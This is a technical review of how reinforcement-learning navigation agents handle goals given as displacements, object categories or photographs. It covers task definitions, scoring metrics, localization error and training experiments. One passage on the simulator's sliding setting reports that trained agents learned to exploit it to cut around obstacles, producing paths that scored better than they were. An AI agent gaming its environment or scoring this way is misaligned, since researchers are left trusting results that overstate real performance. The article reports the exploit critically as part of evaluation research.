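# How Navigation Agents Represent Goals Given as Displacements, Object Categories or Images

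## The three kinds of navigation goal and how agents are tested

A navigation agent is a computer program that steers a real or simulated robot through a building to a goal. Over the past decade, many researchers have built such agents as neural networks that learn by trial and error in simulated homes. The agent sees through the robot's camera, has no floor plan, and chooses one small movement at a time. Its user can state the goal as a displacement ("5 m forward, 2 m left"), an object category ("find a chair") or a photograph taken at the goal. Each form leaves the agent different things to work out, so what a trained agent stores about the goal and its surroundings may depend on the form it learned from.

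Suppose a robot stands in the hallway of a flat it has never entered, and its owner wants it beside the armchair in the living room. If the goal is a displacement, the robot has a bearing and a straight-line distance from the start, but a wall may block the way. If the goal is the category "chair", the robot has no position to head for and must search, and it may correctly stop at a kitchen chair instead. If the goal is a photograph taken beside the armchair, it specifies the exact spot but gives no direction until the robot's camera shows something that also appears in the photograph. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (leong and Tang, 2025) lists similar main difficulties: path planning and obstacle avoidance for displacements, semantic understanding and search for categories, and matching across viewpoints for photographs.

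### The three tasks

The displacement task is called PointNav, short for point-goal navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) defined it in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, for a working group that wanted to sort out incompatible test protocols. The agent must reach a location given as coordinates. In their example, the agent starts at the origin and the goal is at (100, 300), in metres. They noted that the task is trivial in an empty environment. Walls and furniture make it difficult, because the coordinates don't indicate where those are.

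The same document defined the category task, now usually called ObjectNav. The agent must reach an object of a named category, such as "refrigerator", using prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them. Researchers were still interpreting the task inconsistently two years later, when *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) set out four conditions for success. The agent must issue a stop command, stand somewhere its body fits, and be close to the object's surface, with 1 m as a reasonable starting value. The object must also be visible, although the paper allows a lenient reading ("oracle visibility") that requires only that the agent could see it by turning or tilting its camera on the spot. Any instance of the category counts, and the building must be new to the agent.

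Anderson and colleagues treated an image as another way to specify a point or an object, not as a separate kind of goal. But the image task, ImageNav, already had a founding paper, *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2016). In that paper, the agent received its current camera view and a target photograph, and had to reach the location and viewpoint from which the photograph was taken. Later versions often drop the viewpoint requirement. For example, *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) counts a run as a success if the agent stops within 1 m of the right place, whichever way it faces.

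Most ImageNav studies take their goal photographs from random positions in the building, using a camera identical to the robot's. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) objected to both practices in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*. A random photograph often shows a bare wall or a stretch of hallway, which may not be enough to identify the place. And a person who wants the robot to check whether a laptop is on *their* desk will photograph the desk with a phone, from a person's height. In the researchers' instance version of the task, the photograph shows one particular object and the agent must go to that object. If it shows a bed, stopping at a different bed is a failure. They kept only photographs that showed more than 70% of the object's observable surface. The goal camera's height varied between 0.8 and 1.5 m and its horizontal field of view between 60° and 120°, while the robot's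 camera sat at 1.31 m with a field of view of 58°, so the agent might never see exactly the same picture through its own camera.

### Coordinates and who keeps them up to date

A displacement is measured relative to a frame, which consists of an origin and a set of axes. Three frames matter for navigation agents. The *egocentric frame* has its origin at the agent's current position and its axes aligned with the agent's current heading. The *episode frame* stays fixed at the agent's position and heading at the start of the episode (one run). The *global frame* is fixed to the building, with its origin at, say, the front door, and is the same in every run. The episode and global frames are both *allocentric*, meaning they do not move with the agent.

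A goal given as "5 m forward, 2 m left" keeps those coordinates for the whole run in the episode frame. In the egocentric frame, they change as the robot moves. If the robot drives 3 m straight ahead, they become 2 m forward and 2 m left. If it then turns left by 90°, they become 2 m forward and 2 m right, although neither the goal nor the robot's position has changed during the turn. In the global frame, the goal might lie at (12, 7), and it would keep those coordinates even if the robot started its next run from a different room.

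Early PointNav papers tended not to discuss whether the agent should receive the displacement once, at the start, or a fresh egocentric displacement after every step. In *Habitat*, the paper that introduced the most widely used simulator for this research, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) pointed out that giving the displacement once is more realistic, since it is hard to imagine a real task in which something keeps reporting the exact remaining displacement. They therefore defined the task with a static goal and left the updating to the agent's sensors. They equipped their agents with GPS+Compass, a simulated sensor that reports the agent's exact position and heading relative to its start.

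The two versions are nearly equivalent when the agent has that sensor. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) uses the readings to recompute the goal's egocentric coordinates at each step and gives them to the network, so the network never has to keep track of the goal itself. Without the sensor, an agent must estimate its own motion, and its errors add up. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate visual odometry module for this, a network that compares two successive camera images and outputs the change in position and heading between them.

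GPS+Compass is a generous idealisation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a small wheeled robot could locate itself in a laboratory room. Its wheel and inertial sensors were off by about 40 cm on average, while a PointNav agent normally has to stop within half that distance of its goal. A laser scanner reduced the error to about 7 cm. In 2020, the organisers of the main PointNav competition removed GPS+Compass and added noise to the robot's movements and camera (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*).

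ObjectNav agents usually have GPS+Compass too. It helps them track where they have been, but it is less useful to them than to PointNav agents because they have no goal vector to update. Many ImageNav agents don't have it. For example, Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Image-Goal Navigation*, gave their agent panoramic images instead of a narrow forward view, but no position or depth. Comparing agents across tasks is therefore difficult, because a difference between a PointNav agent and an ImageNav agent may come from the goal or from the sensor.

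### The simulated homes

Nearly all training takes place in simulation. Three collections of buildings come from 3D scans of real interiors. According to Ieong and Tang, Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D) has 1,000 buildings with 112,500 m² of navigable floor, Gibson has 571 scenes with about 82,000 m², and Matterport3D has 90 buildings with about 30,000 m². AI2-THOR, which Zhu and colleagues built for their image-goal work, is synthetic. It began as 32 rooms that artists modelled from reference pictures and now includes 10,000 procedurally generated houses.

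In most studies, the agent can step forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 10° or 30°, or stop. ObjectNav agents may also tilt the camera up and down. Zhu and colleagues used coarser movements, with steps of 0.5 m and turns of 90°, so their agent moves on a grid. A run ends when the agent stops or reaches the action limit, typically 500 or 1,000.

Some earlier work did not require a stop action and counted a run as a success as soon as the agent came near the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommended against this because an agent could then stumble on the goal without recognising it. Recognising the goal is a large part of the problem when it is given as a category or a photograph, but a PointNav agent with GPS+Compass only has to notice that the remaining displacement is close to zero.

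When an agent drives into a wall at an angle, a simulator setting called *sliding* determines whether it glides along the wall or stops. Kadian and colleagues ran nine PointNav models on a robot in a real room and in a simulated 3D scan of the same room. The correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18 with sliding on, but 0.844 with it off. They found that agents had learned to exploit sliding to cut around obstacles. The simulator made the resulting paths look better than they were, because it measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, and that line could pass through the wall. Most researchers now turn sliding off, but Monaci and colleagues report that it remains on by default in the simulator, that some influential code leaves it on, and that the choice affects what image-goal agents learn.

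Agents are normally tested in buildings they have never seen. A common split uses 72 Gibson scenes for training and 14 others for testing. I think the difference between seen and unseen buildings matters more for studying memory than for ranking agents. An agent that trains for weeks in one flat can store the layout in its network weights, whereas an agent in a new flat can use only general patterns (kitchens tend to have refrigerators) and whatever it has picked up since the run began.

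 Zhu and colleagues' agent belongs partly to the first type, since its network contains layers specific to each training scene.

Savva and colleagues also filtered out easy runs by discarding most of those in which the shortest walkable path was barely longer than the straight-line distance. On Gibson, this cut the share of near-straight runs from 37% to 10%. They found that every score was inflated without the filter.

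### Scores

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. What counts as close enough varies a good deal. For the instance version of ImageNav, *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (2023) uses a different rule from that of Krantz and colleagues, who proposed the task.

| Study | Goal | Where the agent must stop | Exact position sensor |
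|---|---|---|---|
| Savva and colleagues | displacement | within 0.2 m of the goal | yes |
| Partsey and colleagues, realistic version | displacement | within 0.36 m of the goal | no |
| Batra and colleagues, 2020 Habitat competition | category | within 0.1 m of a valid viewpoint, itself within 1 m of the object | yes |
| Krantz and colleagues | photograph of an object | within 0.1 m of a valid viewpoint, itself within 1 m of the object | yes |
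| *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* | photograph of an object | within 1 m of the object | yes |
| Monaci and colleagues | photograph from a place | within 1 m of that place | no |
| Mezghani and colleagues | panorama from a place | within 1 m of that place | no |

Success rates of 90% on two tasks need not reflect equal precision, because a success radius of 1 m covers 25 times the area of one of 0.2 m.

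The second standard score, SPL (success weighted by path length), also takes account of detours. Anderson and colleagues defined it over N runs as

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{s_1 e_1 + s_2 e_2 + \dots + s_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_k = \frac{d_k}{\max(d_k, t_k)}$$

where, for each run k, s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, e is the efficiency of the route, d is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and t is the distance the agent travelled. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent succeeds after travelling 16 m, the run scores 10/16 = 0.625. If it travels 16 m and stops in the wrong place, the run scores 0.

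Quite different agents can have the same SPL. An agent that takes the shortest path but succeeds only half the time scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Batra and colleagues list further defects. An agent that narrowly misses the goal scores the same as one that never moves. SPL doesn't count turning on the spot, so an agent can look all the way round before every step without lowering its score. A 2 m detour also reduces the score to 0.6 when the shortest path is 3 m, but only to 0.91 when it is 20 m.

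In ObjectNav, SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest path to the *nearest* instance of the category. An agent that starts 2 m from one chair and drives 10 m to another succeeds but scores 0.2. Choosing the shortest path requires already knowing the building, so an agent that has to search will usually take a longer one even if it steers well. A lower SPL on ObjectNav than on PointNav is therefore weak evidence of worse navigation.

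### How the agents learn, and how researchers look inside them

Most of these agents are *recurrent policies*. A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each available action, and a recurrent one also carries a memory, which is a vector of numbers, from one step to the next. At each step the network encodes the camera image and the goal, combines them with the previous action and the old memory to produce a new memory, and uses the new memory to pick an action. The memory in Wijmans and colleagues' agent is an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with two layers of 512 units. The agent is trained with a reward that equals, at each step, the reduction in its walking distance to the goal minus 0.01. The reward is therefore 0.24 for a 0.25 m step along the shortest route, −0.01 for a turn, and −0.26 for a step directly back. A successful stop adds up to 2.5, depending on the efficiency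 of the route. The simulator computes the distances from its own model of the building, which the agent cannot access. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm slightly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and slightly lowers the probability of the others. Wijmans and colleagues repeated this over 2.5 billion steps. The reward doesn't specify what the memory should contain, so if a map forms there, it is either because something map-like helped the agent collect reward or as a by-product.

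To find out what the memory contains, researchers train a *decoder*, often called a probe. They freeze the agent, record its internal state at many moments along with a true quantity such as its position, and train a separate model to predict that quantity from the state. Muryy, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, did this with Zhu and colleagues' image-goal network, which has no recurrent memory and sees only its last four frames. The agent's location could be decoded from the network's internal state, but the states grouped mainly by which goal the agent was pursuing and which way its camera pointed.

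Successfully decoding information from an agent's memory shows that the information is present in a form the decoder can extract, but not that the agent uses it. A camera image of a familiar room determines roughly where the camera is, so a flexible enough decoder might recover position from states that merely preserve the image. An agent with GPS+Compass receives its position at every step, so decoding that position from its memory reveals little. It is more informative to decode something the current inputs do not supply, such as the location of a wall the agent passed fifty steps ago. Failure to decode information is also inconclusive, because a different decoder might have succeeded. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing or removing part of the memory, or giving it to another agent, and see whether behaviour changes.

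## What each kind of goal tells the agent and what it leaves out

A decoder can find only what a researcher trains it to look for, so it helps to work out beforehand what an agent would have to store. For each kind of goal, this means identifying what gives the agent a direction and a distance, what indicates that it should stop, and what it has to remember on the way. The answers follow from geometry and the task rules, so they hold for any agent, although a trained network may meet the requirements messily.

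### Keeping a displacement up to date

A displacement gives the agent a direction and a distance at the first step. To keep them correct as it moves, the agent has to convert the goal from the episode frame to the egocentric frame. Let x point forward and y point left from the starting pose. The goal is at (g_x, g_y), the agent is at (p_x, p_y), and θ is the angle by which the agent has turned to the left since the start. Subtracting the agent's position from the goal's gives the remaining displacement along the starting axes. Rotating the result by −θ expresses it along the agent's current axes:

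$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} g_x - p_x \\ g_y - p_y \end{pmatrix}$$

Here a is the distance ahead and b the distance to the left.

Suppose the goal is at (5, 2), and the agent has reached (2, −2) and faces 90° to the left of its starting heading. Subtracting the agent's position from the goal's gives (3, 4), and rotating the result by −90° gives (4, −3), so the goal is 4 m ahead and 3 m to the right. The left turn puts what was to the agent's left ahead of it, and what was ahead on its right. The straight-line distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5 m, and the bearing is about 37° to the right. By default, the sensor described in AI Habitat's *PointGoalWithGPSCompassSensorConfig class* gives agents the goal as this kind of distance and angle.

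An agent can also update the goal one action at a time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) takes the previous estimate of the goal's egocentric position and applies the estimated movement to it. An exact 0.25 m step forward changes (4, −3) to (3.75, −3), and a left turn rotates the vector to the right by the same angle. With exact motion estimates, both methods give the same answer, but the first requires storing the goal, the agent's position and its heading, while the second requires only two numbers. An agent that stored only those two numbers could reach the goal but couldn't point back to where it started.

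Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, point out that exact localization makes the decision to stop trivial. Without it, the agent can rely only on its own estimate of the remaining displacement. A goal at (5, 2) may be bare carpet, so the agent can't use its camera to confirm that it has arrived, as it could if the goal were a chair.

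### How a small heading error spreads

Suppose the goal is 10 m straight ahead and the agent's estimate of its heading is off by a constant 2°, less than a tenth of a single 30° turn. The agent drives 10 m along what it takes to be the right line and stops 2 × 10 × sin 1° ≈ 0.35 m from the goal, which is almost the full 0.36 m success radius that Partsey and colleagues use. The agent has no sign of the error because it estimates that the remaining displacement is zero.

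With a constant heading error, the position error grows in proportion to distance. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (2023) describes the same linear growth for a NASA aircraft designed to fly on Saturn's moon Titan. A heading error of 0.4° would put the aircraft about 7 m off course per kilometre. The position error grows because the agent calculates its position from its heading. If the agent had its exact position at every step and misjudged only its heading, it would keep correcting its course and reach the goal along a slight curve.

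Errors that accumulate are worse. Suppose each 0.25 m step adds an independent, random heading error with a standard deviation of 0.5°. Each error tilts that step and every later one, so early errors shift the final position more. The sideways error has a standard deviation of about 0.32 m after 10 m and 0.91 m after 20 m, so doubling the distance nearly triples the error. If a compass corrected the heading before each step, the standard deviation after 10 m would be about 0.014 m.

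In *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain*, Cheung and Vickerstaff (2010) discuss the same contrast in animals. Errors in heading matter much more than errors in step length, except on very short journeys. If a walker without a compass tries to keep to a straight line, the walker's average final position approaches a fixed limit as the number of steps grows. They cite a limit of roughly 100 m for people. They also prove that only one of four general classes of spatial representation tolerates noise in the brain's own updating, although all four are equivalent without noise. The critical factor is whether errors in angle accumulate. They are unsure how far this applies to robots, whose arithmetic is very precise, so their results don't settle which frame a trained agent should use.

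Collisions add another kind of error. Datta and colleagues tested *dead reckoning*, in which the agent assumes that each forward command moves it exactly 0.25 m and each turn command rotates it exactly 10°. Even in a simulator without random noise, a wall can shorten a step. One fully blocked step puts the position estimate off by 0.25 m, which is more than the 0.2 m success radius in the original Habitat experiments. A dead-reckoning agent cannot correct this error.

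These calculations suggest that an agent without exact localization will usually get near the goal but stop in the wrong place. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (Grande, Batra and Wijmans, 2021) reports this pattern in agents that made reliable progress towards the goal but failed to stop precisely at it.

### A known direction and an unknown route

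Even exact coordinates don't give the agent a route. A goal 1 m away may be on the other side of a wall, with the nearest door 8 m down the corridor. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues recommended measuring closeness to the goal by walking distance instead of straight-line distance.

*Bug algorithms* steer a robot using the goal's direction and distance, with very little memory. *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles* (Lumelsky and Stepanov, 1987) describes a point-sized robot that has its own coordinates and the goal's, and detects obstacles only by touch. When it hits one, it has no basis for choosing between left and right, so it always turns the same way.

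The simplest rule is to head for the goal, follow any wall that blocks the way, and leave the wall as soon as the way toward the goal is clear. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*, call this rule Com, for "common sense". It needs no memory, but it can fail in a room whose only door faces away from the goal. The robot follows the wall, leaves it too early, drives back into the same room and repeats the loop.

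Lumelsky and Stepanov's Bug1 avoids such loops by walking all the way round each obstacle and recording the point on its boundary closest to the goal. It then returns to that point by the shorter way and sets off for the goal again. Each departure point is closer to the goal than the point where the robot hit the obstacle, and the next obstacle it hits is closer still, so it can never return to an obstacle it has left. If D is the straight-line distance from start to goal and p₁, p₂ and so on are the perimeters of the obstacles within distance D of the goal, the path is never longer than

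$$D + 1.5\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots)$$

For the goal at (5, 2), D is 5.4 m. If the only obstacle has a perimeter of 12 m, the robot travels at most 23.4 m. It needs to store only the closest point and two running totals of distance travelled. According to LaValle (2020), it can tell without a marker that it has circled the obstacle, because its reading of the goal repeats.

In Bug2, the robot moves along an imaginary line from start to goal. When it hits an obstacle, it follows the obstacle's edge until it meets the line again at a point closer to the goal than where it hit, then continues along the line. Around a simple convex obstacle, the robot never travels more than one perimeter, so the limit in the example falls to 17.4 m. If the obstacle is maze-like and the line crosses it many times, the robot may follow the same stretch of wall repeatedly.

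Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that no algorithm with the same information can always avoid long detours. For any such algorithm, some building would force the robot to travel almost D plus the sum of the perimeters. Their proof uses a long dead-end corridor whose open end faces away from the goal. The robot has to move away from the goal to leave the corridor, and the goal's coordinates don't indicate how far.

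McGuire and colleagues ran several of these algorithms in 200 randomly generated floor plans, each 14 m by 14 m. With perfect localization, Com reached the goal in about 60% of them. Four versions that stored earlier distances, places or the starting line reached it in about 90%, on paths roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as the shortest route. When the researchers added enough noise to the robot's estimate of its own motion, Com did best. The other algorithms compared the robot's estimated position with stored values that no longer matched, and in one run the robot mistook a new place for one it had visited and turned round.

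An agent with exact localization doesn't need a map to reach most displacement goals, though a map could shorten its route. Memory of places becomes less useful as localization gets worse. An agent with a camera can avoid part of a detour if it sees a doorway or a dead end early. Researchers have used a Bug algorithm as a baseline for trained agents that have no camera.

### Searching for a category

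Travelling to a displacement goal resembles *homing*, an animal's ability to return to its nest. Many animals do this by path integration, which *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* describes as continuous tracking of the distance and direction of one's own movements. It works even in unfamiliar surroundings, because the animal needs to track only its own movements. An agent looking for a category can't navigate this way, because even a perfect record of its movements doesn't give it a location to aim for.

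Under the conditions that Batra and colleagues set, a category goal consists of the zones around every object of the right category, and the agent may stop in any of them. In the 2020 Habitat competition, each Matterport3D building has on average about four objects of a given category. With the 1 m limit, the zone around a small object in the middle of an open floor covers just over 3 m², so four such zones would cover about 2% of the average floor area, which Anderson and colleagues put at 560 m². Real zones vary with the furniture around them, but an agent is unlikely to succeed by stopping at random.

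The word "refrigerator" gives the agent no direction or distance, but it lets the agent use general knowledge about where refrigerators are usually found. For example, a tiled floor behind a half-open door may belong to a kitchen. Such clues help the agent decide where to search first, but they can't guarantee that the object is there.

Unlike homing, searching requires the agent to remember where it has already looked. Suppose a refrigerator is equally likely to be in any of six rooms. An agent that never repeats a room inspects 3.5 rooms on average before finding it, while one that picks a room at random each time inspects six. To avoid repeats, the agent needs some record of which places it has explored, but not an accurate floor plan. This record grows with the size of the building, whereas a PointNav agent can manage with two numbers that give the goal's relative position.

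Once the object comes into view, the agent can work out the object's direction from its position in the image and get its distance from a depth camera. The agent can then treat the object as a displacement goal and use the conversion described above, even if a table hides the object for part of the approach. Small localization errors matter less here, because the agent can measure the object's position again whenever it sees it.

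An agent searching for an object category has to decide whether an object it sees belongs to that category before heading towards it. The competition's 21 categories listed "chair", "stool", "sofa" and "seating" separately, so an agent told to find a "chair" fails if it stops at a bar stool, although many people would accept the stool. Such mistakes are more likely in long searches. If an object detector wrongly reports a chair in 1 of every 200 views, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 views is 63%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring views look alike, so real errors come in clusters. The agent can require stronger evidence before it stops, but it will then miss more real chairs.

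### Finding the place in a photograph

A photograph contains more detail than a category name, but an agent can calculate a direction from it only when its current view overlaps with the goal view. If both images show the same points, such as a door handle and the corners of a picture frame, the positions of those points in the two images constrain the *relative pose*, the translation and rotation between the two cameras. Two ordinary colour images give the direction of the translation but not its length, since a doll's house and a full-size house can produce identical pictures. A depth camera or a known movement of the robot can supply the length. The agent can then use the translation as a displacement goal and pursue it even when the matched points leave its view.

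Pose recovery doesn't work unless the agent's current view overlaps with the goal image. Deng, Yuan and Fang (2026), in *AnyImageNav*, call the calculation "meaningless" before then, and their system explores until the current view resembles the goal image. During the search, the goal image still offers hints, much as a category does. A bathtub in the image suggests a bathroom, and dark floorboards may rule out a carpeted room.

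An agent in the right place may still see nothing that appears in the goal image. In the instance task of Krantz and colleagues, the robot's camera has a horizontal field of view of 42°. If the robot stands exactly where the goal photograph was taken, and the goal camera had a field of view of 60°, the two views overlap at only about 28% of the robot's possible headings. With a 120° goal camera, they overlap at about 45%. An agent should therefore look around before it rules out a place, though a panoramic camera avoids the problem. Two photographs of the same sofa, one from the front and one from behind, may also have no visible surface in common.

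In the original version of ImageNav, the agent must stop where the camera stood, which may be several metres from anything in the picture. Recognising what the photograph shows isn't enough, because the agent also has to judge distance by the apparent size and arrangement of objects. If the photograph shows a painting 3 m away, standing 1 m further back, at the edge of the usual success radius, makes the painting look 25% smaller. If the painting is 10 m away, the same error makes it look only about 9% smaller, so distant scenery is a poor guide to the exact spot. This problem is smaller in the instance version, where the agent only has to reach the object.

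Some photographs fit more than one place. Identical hotel rooms can match a photograph equally well, and a photograph of a bare wall may produce too few matches to identify any room. More accurate geometry won't help the agent tell apart two places that look the same. The agent would need a wider view or some knowledge of how the rooms connect, which the photograph may not provide.

Deng and colleagues sorted the 174 failures from 1,000 runs on the instance task, in which their system had a depth camera and the robot's recorded position. In 26.4% of the failures, the system never found the goal. In 15.0%, it accepted a similar-looking but wrong place, often because of symmetrical furniture or identically decorated rooms. In 7.5%, it reached the right area but rejected it, typically in a confined space with few reliable matches. In 31.6%, the largest group, it reached the right area but calculated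 the wrong pose, so overlap makes the calculation possible but not reliable. In the remaining 19.5%, the robot got stuck.

### Predicted failures

If this analysis is right, agents should tend to fail in the following ways. These predictions come from geometry and the task rules, not from measurements.

| Goal | Predicted failure while travelling or searching | Predicted failure when stopping |
|---|---|---|
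| Displacement, with exact position | long detours or loops behind walls | few errors |
| Displacement, with estimated position | drift that grows with distance, turns and collisions | stops near the goal but outside the success radius |
| Object category | runs out of actions, or searches the same rooms again | stops at a similar object from another category, or passes a correct one |
| Photograph | runs out of actions before the views overlap | stops at a similar-looking place, or fails to recognise the right one |

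## Training experiments with displacement goals

If the geometric argument is right, a PointNav agent with exact localization should stop in the right place but sometimes take long detours, while an agent that estimates its own position should get near the goal but miss it. Researchers have tested both predictions by training similar agents with and without GPS+Compass.

### With exact localization

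Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent with a recurrent network that receives depth images and the goal, expressed as a distance plus the cosine and sine of the bearing. The agent has no built-in map, route planner or obstacle detector.

Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent for 2.5 billion steps, using 64 graphics processors for 2.75 days. At one step per second, a person would need about 80 years to take that many steps. Savva and colleagues had stopped after 75 million steps, while their agents were still improving. The agent trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached 90% of its peak performance within the first 100 million steps but kept improving past 1 billion.

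In validation buildings it had not seen before, one version of the agent succeeded in 99.9% of runs, with an SPL of 0.959. A larger version scored 99.7% and 0.969, and on the competition's separate test set it scored 98.0% and 0.948. The SPL is more surprising than the success rate, because an agent without a floor plan can only keep its paths this short by picking the right doorway almost every time.

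The researchers hypothesize that the agent learned how homes and offices are usually laid out. Training on more buildings did help. SPL rose from 0.922 to 0.956 when they added Matterport3D's 90 buildings to the standard 72, and by the same amount when they instead added Gibson buildings with poor scans. But a version without a camera, which could use little except typical layouts and the goal vector, scored only about 0.3 on runs of 20 to 25 m, against 0.95 for the version with a depth camera. Typical layouts therefore can't by themselves explain the agent's performance on long runs, and the depth image must contribute a great deal.

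The agent also took some detours that aren't visible in the averages. In a set of longer runs, 54% had an SPL below 0.99. These runs averaged 0.85, yet 99.0% of them succeeded, some after the agent took a wrong turn and backtracked. As expected, the agent did worst where the walking distance was much greater than the straight-line distance, though it usually still reached the goal. A few failures came from problems with the simulation. Short flights of stairs caused trouble, and the position sensor didn't report height. The scan of one building was missing an entire wall, and the agent almost never left that spot once it got there.

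### Without the position sensor

When Wijmans and colleagues removed GPS+Compass from an agent with a colour camera, its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. The 2020 competition also removed GPS+Compass, and its baseline agent, trained with the same method, succeeded in 0.3% of runs. But the competition added noise to the camera and motors and turned off sliding too, so the success rate alone doesn't show which change caused the failures.

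Partsey and colleagues separated these changes by keeping the noise, leaving sliding off and giving the agent exact GPS+Compass readings. The agent succeeded in 99.8% of runs in the Gibson validation buildings, so noise and the loss of sliding had almost no effect on whether it arrived. Its SPL was lower, at 0.798. To find out how high SPL could be under the same noise, they wrote a planner that had the true floor plan and always chose the movement that most reduced the remaining walking distance. The planner's SPL was only 0.845, because noisy movements push a robot off the shortest path and sometimes into a wall. It succeeded in 98.6% of runs, slightly less often than the trained agent.

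Motor noise can hurt an agent that has not trained with it, but missing localization does far more damage. When Datta and colleagues switched an agent with exact localization from perfect to noisy motors, its success rate fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Retraining with the noise raised it to 92.4%. An agent they trained without any position information succeeded in only 9.9% of runs, even with perfect motors.

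### Near the goal but in the wrong place

A success rate of 9.9% suggests that the agent could barely navigate, but on average it ended its runs 1.57 m from the goal. To give credit for this progress, Datta and colleagues introduced SoftSPL. Using the symbols from the SPL formula, where d is the length of the shortest path from the start and e is the efficiency of the route, it is

$$\mathrm{SoftSPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{r_k}{d_k}\right)e_k$$

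where r is the walking distance that remains when the run ends. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent drives almost straight there but stops 0.5 m short, the run scores 0.95 on SoftSPL and, with a success radius of 0.2 m, 0 on SPL. An agent that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score. Without localization, Datta and colleagues' agent had a SoftSPL of 0.726, not far below the 0.865 of the agent with exact localization. Their SPLs were 0.096 and 0.866.

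Grande and colleagues argue that SPL and SoftSPL measure different abilities. An agent can score on SPL only if it stops inside a small zone, which requires an accurate estimate of its own position. SoftSPL doesn't require this, so they treat it as a measure of how well the agent chooses its route.

Their training experiments fit this reading. They added *auxiliary losses*, extra training objectives that made the network predict its position, heading and latest movement. They also gave the network its true position during training, but penalised it according to how much of that information it used. This *information bottleneck* was meant to let the agent learn to navigate first and to track its position later. When an agent learns both at once, its improving routes bring new views, on which its position estimates are worse.

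With both additions and a larger reward for stopping near the centre of the success zone, the agent's success rate in noise-free conditions rose from 11.5% to 75.1%, while SoftSPL rose only from 0.683 to 0.786. Most of the gain came from the auxiliary losses. In shorter training runs, removing them lowered SPL by more than 0.45, although the agents still made good progress toward the goal. The bottleneck mainly sped up learning. Grande and colleagues found that the agent didn't learn to stop reliably unless they fed its predicted position back into the part of the network that chooses actions.

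Datta and colleagues tested a classical robot program that built a map, located itself with standard non-learned software and planned a path. In noise-free conditions it succeeded in 70.8% of runs, compared with 53.5% for their best learned agent without GPS+Compass. However, it moved less efficiently, with a SoftSPL of 0.584 against 0.813, partly because it took a random action about one time in ten.

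SPL and SoftSPL don't cleanly separate accurate stopping from route choice. SPL also falls when an agent takes a detour, so the plain success rate is a better indicator of accurate stopping. SoftSPL can fall because of poor localization, since an agent with a badly wrong position estimate may drive into the wrong room. In Datta and colleagues' results with noisy motors, one fixed policy had a SoftSPL of 0.280 with an outdated motion estimator and 0.494 with a recalibrated one, so the whole difference came from localization. SoftSPL is a fair measure of route choice only when the position estimates are reasonably good.

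### Estimated motion as a replacement sensor

Most attempts to restore localization use visual odometry to update the goal vector. Datta and colleagues trained their odometry network on 72,000 pairs of depth images, then trained a policy that received its estimates. With noise-free motors, the agent succeeded in 53.5% of runs, compared with 31.1% for dead reckoning, which can't detect when a wall has shortened a step. In most of its failures, the agent stopped short of the goal because its estimated position was already there.

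They also tested whether the odometry network and the policy could be changed independently. After adding noise to the motors, they retrained only the odometry network. This recalibration raised SoftSPL to 0.494, but success rose only from 1.9% to 5.8%, and retraining the policy as well brought it to just 6.0%. The existing policy could steer with the new estimates, but the estimates weren't accurate enough for it to stop within 0.2 m of the goal.

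Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the swap. Datta and colleagues' policy had learned with estimated readings, but Zhao and colleagues trained theirs only with exact GPS+Compass readings, then replaced the sensor with visual odometry and changed nothing else. In the validation buildings, success fell from 97% to 81%, but SoftSPL stayed at 0.70. Training the policy further with the estimated readings raised success by only one point. On the competition's test set, the agent succeeded in 69.8% of runs without this extra training and 71.7% with it.

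After the swap, the policy kept making progress just as efficiently but more often stopped in the wrong place. The simplest explanation is that it heads where the current vector points, steers around obstacles, and stops when the vector is close to zero. Wijmans and colleagues had already found that a second network could direct a frozen PointNav agent by supplying new goal coordinates at every step, which fits this explanation. Because the vector was always correct during training, the policy could have learned to check it against its own record, for example by remembering the original displacement and tracking its movements through the camera. A policy that relied heavily on such a record, though, should have resisted the drifting vector or wandered when the two disagreed. But a policy can follow the vector and still record its position in memory, so these experiments don't show what the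 memory contains.

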